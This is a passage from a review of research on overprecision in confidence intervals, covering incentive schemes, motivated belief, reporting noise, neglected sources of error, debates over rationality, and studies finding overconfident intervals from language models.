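Researchers can pay for each bound separately, which weakens the point about incentives. They can deduct 19 points for every unit by which the truth exceeds the upper bound, and one point for every unit by which it falls below it. The best upper bound is then the 0.95 fractile, and reversing the penalties works for the lower bound. But this scheme replaces the interval question with two questions about single bounds, so higher hit rates could come from that change instead of the money. Money alone may also not be enough. Bar-Hillel and Neter asked people to predict, from a description, which academic department or broader field someone belonged to. People often chose the department, even in a study where the broader field had the higher expected payoff.

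The habit explanation also predicts that intervals will be about right or too wide when researchers request a low confidence level. Teigen reports that Langnickel and Zeisberger's participants gave intervals that were too narrow at 90% but not at 60% or 30%. But Alpert and Raiffa's students gave intervals that were too narrow even at 50%, so habit cannot be the only cause.

### Listeners who prefer precise advisers

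Speakers may also narrow their intervals to look competent. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners notice a vague answer at once but may learn only much later, if at all, that a precise one was wrong.

Listeners' attitudes to precision are inconsistent, though. In an early study of what Teigen calls the preciseness paradox, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider interval that contained it, even though the interval is true whenever the estimate is. But when Teigen asked other people which statement they would be more sceptical about, they also chose the precise one. Trust in precision also depends on the subject. In studies by Joslyn and LeClerc, people trusted single-value weather forecasts less than forecasts with a range. Confident advisers also lose their advantage once listeners can check the advisers' accuracy.

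A wide interval looks worst when the question is about a fixed fact. A wide range for the price of a flight may show that the speaker knows how much fares vary, but a wide range for the length of the flight path can only show ignorance. Most studies of overprecision ask about fixed facts. However, their participants usually fill in a questionnaire with no listener present, so the wish to impress could affect them only through habit or because they want to impress the researcher.

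### The desire to hold a favoured belief

People may also want a particular answer to be true. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) asked Americans numerical questions on nine political topics, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave their median estimate and the 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles, which bound a 50% interval. Thaler rewarded each bound separately, using a three-to-one version of the rule described above.

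| Questions and participants | Hit rate of 50% intervals |
|---|---|
| Political topics, all | 46.6% |
| Political topics, partisans | 44.2% |
| Political topics, moderates | 48.8% |
| Own performance in the experiment | 42.0% |
| A random number from 0 to 100 | 54.6% |

Participants were classed as partisans if their ratings of the two parties differed by more than the median difference. Partisans had a significantly lower hit rate than moderates. The lowest hit rate was for estimates of participants' own performance, where nearly everyone has a preferred answer.

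Thaler argues that motivation shifts the whole belief in the favoured direction, so the interval misses because it is in the wrong place. If beliefs are otherwise calibrated and follow a normal curve, a shift of about half a standard deviation is enough to lower the hit rate from 50% to 44%. Another part of the experiment supports this explanation. Participants received messages saying that the answer was above or below their median, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. If the median reflects what a participant really believes, both messages are equally likely, so their content gives no clue to whether the source is right. Participants still thought messages that favoured their party were about nine percentage points more likely to be true.

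The effect on intervals is small. Partisans fell six points short of 50%, while 90% intervals often fall short by 40 points or more. The comparison with moderates is also correlational, and the two groups may differ in what they know. The random number is a poor baseline, because anyone can work out that the middle half of the range runs from 25 to 75. But Thaler's other neutral questions, about the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States, also gave intervals that were slightly too wide.

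Motivated belief can add to overprecision when people care about the answer, but it cannot explain why their intervals so often miss quantities they have no stake in, such as the length of the Nile or the weight of a zebra's brain. Nor can it explain why the same person is more overconfident when producing an interval than when judging one, since a favoured belief should distort both answers.

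## Whether overprecision is an artifact, an error or partly rational

A hit rate of 50% for 90% intervals can support three conclusions. The shortfall may be an artifact, meaning that people's beliefs are sound but the procedure turns them into intervals that miss too often. In that case, it should disappear when researchers correct for noise or measure confidence without intervals. If it is an error, people should be failing to take something relevant into account, and their choices should also be affected. If it is partly rational, a reasonable person with the same evidence and aims would have given similar answers. Hit rates alone can't establish that, because they only measure how often the intervals contain the true value.

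### Random error in the bounds

In 1994 the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in people's reports can make sound judgments look overconfident, and intervals are especially prone to this. Suppose someone's beliefs about the length of the Nile are perfectly calibrated and normally distributed, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 4,000 and 8,000 kilometres. If error lowers their reported upper bound to 7,400, the interval loses 7.5 percentage points of probability. If error raises it to 8,600, the interval gains only 3.4 points, because the curve is lower there. Errors that are equally likely in both directions therefore leave the average width unchanged but make the intervals contain the truth less often. When the standard deviation of the errors in each bound is half that of the person's beliefs, 90% intervals contain the truth 86% of the time.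 When the two standard deviations are equal, the rate is about 76%.

Soll and Klayman (2004) examined how much of the shortfall such noise could explain. They asked some people for an 80% interval as a single range and others for the two bounds in separate questions. The single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and the intervals formed from separate bounds did so 57% of the time. Dorst and Mandelkern cite these figures in *The case for overconfidence is overstated* as evidence that how the question is asked affects the result.

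To separate noise from bias, Soll and Klayman compared the average error that people's intervals implied with the actual average error of their best guesses. Under a normal curve, an 80% interval 100 units wide implies that the best guess will be off by about 31 units on average. Unbiased noise would make some intervals too wide and others too narrow, but the average implied error should still match the average actual error. Instead, the implied error was smaller. Noise accounted for some of the overconfidence, but the main cause was that intervals were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

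A rough calculation also suggests that noise is too weak an explanation. Independent errors in the two bounds would lower the hit rate of 80% intervals to 39% only if their standard deviation were 2.3 times that of the belief. The lower bound would then exceed the upper one in about a fifth of answers.

The gap between 39% and 57% still needs an explanation. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* suggests that people recall more varied evidence when they think about each bound separately. It cites a finding that intervals were wider when different people supplied the two bounds than when one person supplied both. Dorst and Mandelkern's account predicts the same result.

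### Beliefs about chance events

In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) challenged the assumption that narrow intervals come from narrow beliefs. They asked people about chance events whose probabilities are known, such as which bin a ball will land in after bouncing down through the rows of pegs on a Galton board. People assigned too little probability to the likely bins and too much to the unlikely ones, so by this standard they weren't certain enough.

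Yet the intervals people gave for the same devices were still too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), including Moore, explain in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* how both results can hold. Someone who knows exactly how the balls are distributed should report that distribution, but someone who might be wrong about it should spread their probabilities more widely to allow for their own error. If people's errors about the centre have the same standard deviation as the balls' positions, good calibration requires a curve 1.41 times as wide as the true distribution. A person whose curve is 1.2 times as wide will look too uncertain compared with the true distribution, but their 90% intervals will contain the ball only 84% of the time.

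*Wide of the mark* therefore refutes one explanation of overprecision, but not overprecision itself. People can be overprecise without underestimating how much the world varies, if they allow too little for being wrong about where its values lie.

In their first experiment, Soll and colleagues asked 594 people to assign probabilities to ranges of values for everyday quantities, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in a particular American city. Their distributions were only slightly more concentrated than the real ones, so they had a fair idea of how much the quantities vary. But they often favoured the wrong ranges, and their confidence averaged about ten points above their accuracy. Telling some of them the true median improved their accuracy but left the spread of their answers almost unchanged, so those who had to guess the median had evidently not widened their distributions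 to allow for error in that guess. In a second experiment, with 672 people, the researchers supplied the most common range for the first three questions and then withheld it, which had no measurable effect on spread.

The third experiment, with 960 people who had passed a short arithmetic test, provides the clearest evidence of an error. One group estimated the percentage of people in the most common of five ranges, whichever range that was. The other group picked the range they thought most common and estimated the chance that a random person would fall in it. The second group's estimates should be lower, because its members may have picked the wrong range.

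| Question | Average estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in the most common range | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance that a random person is in the chosen range | 41.0% | 28.0% |

People estimated the share almost correctly, but they gave nearly the same number for the chance, and that was 13 points too high. They were aware of their ignorance, and those who doubted that they had picked the right range gave lower probabilities, as they should. But confident participants gave a higher number for the chance than for the share, although even complete certainty about the range can only make the two equal.

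### Confidence measured without intervals

In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013), Albert Mannes and Don Moore inferred people's certainty from how far they moved an estimate when errors in one direction were penalized more, without asking for intervals or probabilities. Suppose that underestimating a temperature is penalized three times as heavily as overestimating it. The best estimate is then the 0.75 fractile, which on a normal curve lies 0.67 standard deviations above the median. Someone who raises their estimate by 4 degrees is acting as if their uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 6 degrees. If their errors actually have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, they should have raised it by nearly 7.

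In one study, participants estimated past temperatures in their own city and earned lottery tickets for accuracy, under rules that were more lenient towards errors in one direction. They shifted their estimates in that direction less than their actual knowledge warranted. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, more confident participants shifted less, and only feedback that exaggerated their errors by a factor of two and a half led them to shift enough.

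This result is strong evidence that overprecision is not purely an artifact. A single estimate has no width, so neither noisy bounds nor the wish to give an informative range can explain the result. Misunderstanding the payment rule could explain why people adjusted too little, but not why the adjustment depended on their confidence.

### Neglected ways of being wrong

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes that people are overprecise because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong. For example, someone might estimate the length of the Nile from a remembered map by adding something for Sudan to the length of Egypt. They may allow for misjudging both distances but forget that the river bends and that it begins much further south. Their interval then covers only the errors they thought of. *Known Unknowns* (2015) makes the related argument that people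 focus on the evidence they have and neglect the evidence they lack, though missing evidence should make them less sure of every answer.

In naive sampling, the cases people fail to recall differ only by chance from those they recall, so a larger sample would solve the problem. It would not help the person with the map, who could go over the same distances many times without remembering the bends. Neglect can therefore also explain errors that many people share, such as the overestimates in Gomilsek and colleagues' animal study.

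Moore argues that neglect also explains why question format matters so much. People who produce an interval have to think of the possible values on their own, whereas a question that lists every possible range includes values they would have overlooked. Soll and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Haran, Moore and Morewedge in which people were better calibrated when they assigned probabilities to a full list of ranges than when they produced a single interval.

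Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Hu and Simmons (2023) tested whether building a full belief distribution reduces overconfidence, and found that it usually made people more confident in their predictions. In seven studies in Campbell's dissertation, which Moore supervised, people who spread probability over all the answers gave their favourite answer a higher probability, on average, than people who first chose an answer and then rated their confidence in it. The difference was larger on difficult questions, where there should be more ways of being wrong to notice. In the animal study, people's hit rates barely changed when they were told to assume that their first estimate was wrong and to think of reasons why. Perhaps people need to think of the particular mistake they are making, and a general instruction doesn't bring it to mind. But unless the theory specifies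 beforehand which possibilities people will neglect, it can accommodate almost any effect of format.

### Intervals from language models

Moore extends the theory to artificial agents, and two studies have since found severe overprecision in language models. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They tested small models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained it 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, so the requested confidence level made hardly any difference.

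Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau by supposing that a model works from a random slice of its own distribution and misses the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, 90% intervals should be right 58.5% of the time and 99% intervals 64%. This fits the plateau fairly well but doesn't explain why a model would use only a slice. GPT-4o-mini also showed a kind of format dependence. Its hit rates rose to between 85% and 90% when the researchers built intervals from the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer.

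Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95% intervals for population statistics. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. Hit rates ranged from 9% to 44%. More reasoning effort widened the intervals on average but did not reliably improve calibration.

These results show that a system can be overprecise without human short-term memory. They are much weaker evidence about motives, because the models learned from human writing, in which people give narrow estimates partly to be informative or look competent. A model could reproduce that habit without having the motives behind it.

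### What miscalibration shows about rationality

In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) argues that researchers infer irrationality from miscalibration too quickly. They measure how confident people are and how often those people are right, then conclude how confident people should have been, which they haven't measured. Dorst mainly discusses questions with two options, such as whether Denver or Phoenix has more inhabitants. On questions like this, 200 people were 75% confident on average and right 45% of the time.

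In one of Dorst's examples, a rational person is certain to be miscalibrated. An urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads, but either all ten will or none will. Misleading evidence can also make a rational person miscalibrated. A student whose teacher handed out an outdated geography book may get many answers wrong without reasoning badly.

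In a 2021 draft of the paper, Dorst explains that miscalibration can still be a sign of overconfidence. If we know nothing relevant that Calvin doesn't, we should trust the confidence his evidence supports. If that evidence supports 80% confidence in each of many answers, we should expect about 80% of them to be right, and a result of 60% is a sign that he was overconfident. The inference fails if we know something he doesn't, for example that the test consists of questions people tend to get wrong. Dorst therefore proposes that researchers first work out how far a rational person's hit rate would depart from their confidence on a given test, and then compare people's actual hit rates with that prediction.

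The argument applies in part to intervals. A single wrong impression of how large animals' brains are could spoil many answers in a set of ten questions about animals, so a low hit rate on one such set is weak evidence of irrationality. But this bad luck should even out across sets, with hit rates too low on some and too high on others. Two-option tests do show errors in both directions, since people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When people produce 90% intervals, however, the intervals are almost never too wide. Soll and colleagues also drew their cities at random from a fixed list, to avoid an excess of misleading questions, and people were still overprecise.

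The best reply to Dorst compares two estimates, so it doesn't require knowing how confident anyone should have been. Whatever people's evidence about commuting times, the chance that a random worker falls in the range they picked can't exceed the share of workers in the most common range, and any doubt about the choice should make it lower. In Soll and colleagues' third experiment, separate groups estimated these two quantities, and their averages were nearly equal. Misleading evidence might explain why both groups were wrong about a city, but it wouldn't explain why doubt about the choice made almost no difference to the average.

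People's 90% intervals are inconsistent in a similar way, since people expect only about 60% of them to contain the true value. Dorst and Mandelkern can answer that the intervals are guesses shaped by the wish to be informative, not reports of belief. They accept that if researchers found a good way to reward true 90% intervals and people still gave narrow ones, that would be a failure of rationality, at least in that setting.

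### Whether intervals widen with the requested confidence

The accounts make different predictions about how much wider people's 99% intervals should be than their 50% intervals. If people read their bounds off a complete normal curve, even one that neglect has made too narrow, their 99% intervals should be 3.8 times as wide. Unbiased noise in the bounds would not change that ratio. Under naive sampling, someone who recalls four cases from a normal distribution should give 99% intervals about 2.1 times as wide as their 50% intervals. If people instead give a customary, informative range whatever the percentage, the widths should be the same.

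When each person is asked for intervals at only one confidence level, the intervals are no wider at higher levels, both in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments and among Jørgensen and colleagues' programming students. The students' median width was 0.8 at 50% confidence and 0.7 at 75%, 90% and 99%. Naive sampling from four cases, scaled to match the width at 50%, predicts about 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 at those higher levels. With about 26 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small increase, but a doubling should have been visible.

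When one person answers at several confidence levels, the intervals do widen as the level rises, as they did for Hansson and colleagues' students. In a 2007 study by Budescu and Du, people gave intervals for stock prices at three confidence levels. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that the 90% intervals were too narrow, the 70% intervals about right, and the 50% intervals too wide. The intervals therefore widened with the confidence level, but by less than they should have.

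The 50% result is a problem for naive sampling, which predicts a hit rate of about 34% for 50% ranges with a sample of four cases. Alpert and Raiffa's students came very close, at 33%. But in a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), Alpert and Raiffa hesitated to tell people to widen their 50% ranges because the results varied so much between questions and individuals. The match with the model may therefore partly reflect their choice of questions.

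Neither design is decisive. People asked for a 50%, a 70% and a 90% interval can see that the answers ought to differ, and may widen the later ones for that reason alone. Separate groups avoid this cue, and their intervals are about equally wide at every level, which counts against the idea that people read fractiles off a sample or a curve. But this doesn't rule out small samples. A person who recalls four cases and always reports the lowest and highest would give the same interval at every level, and it would contain the true value 60% of the time.

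Researchers could combine the designs by asking each person for an interval at one randomly chosen confidence level, then at the other levels. If people use the percentage to set their bounds, those who start with a higher level should give wider first intervals. If people start from a customary range, the first intervals should be equally wide in every group, and differences should appear only once people have a second percentage to compare with the first.
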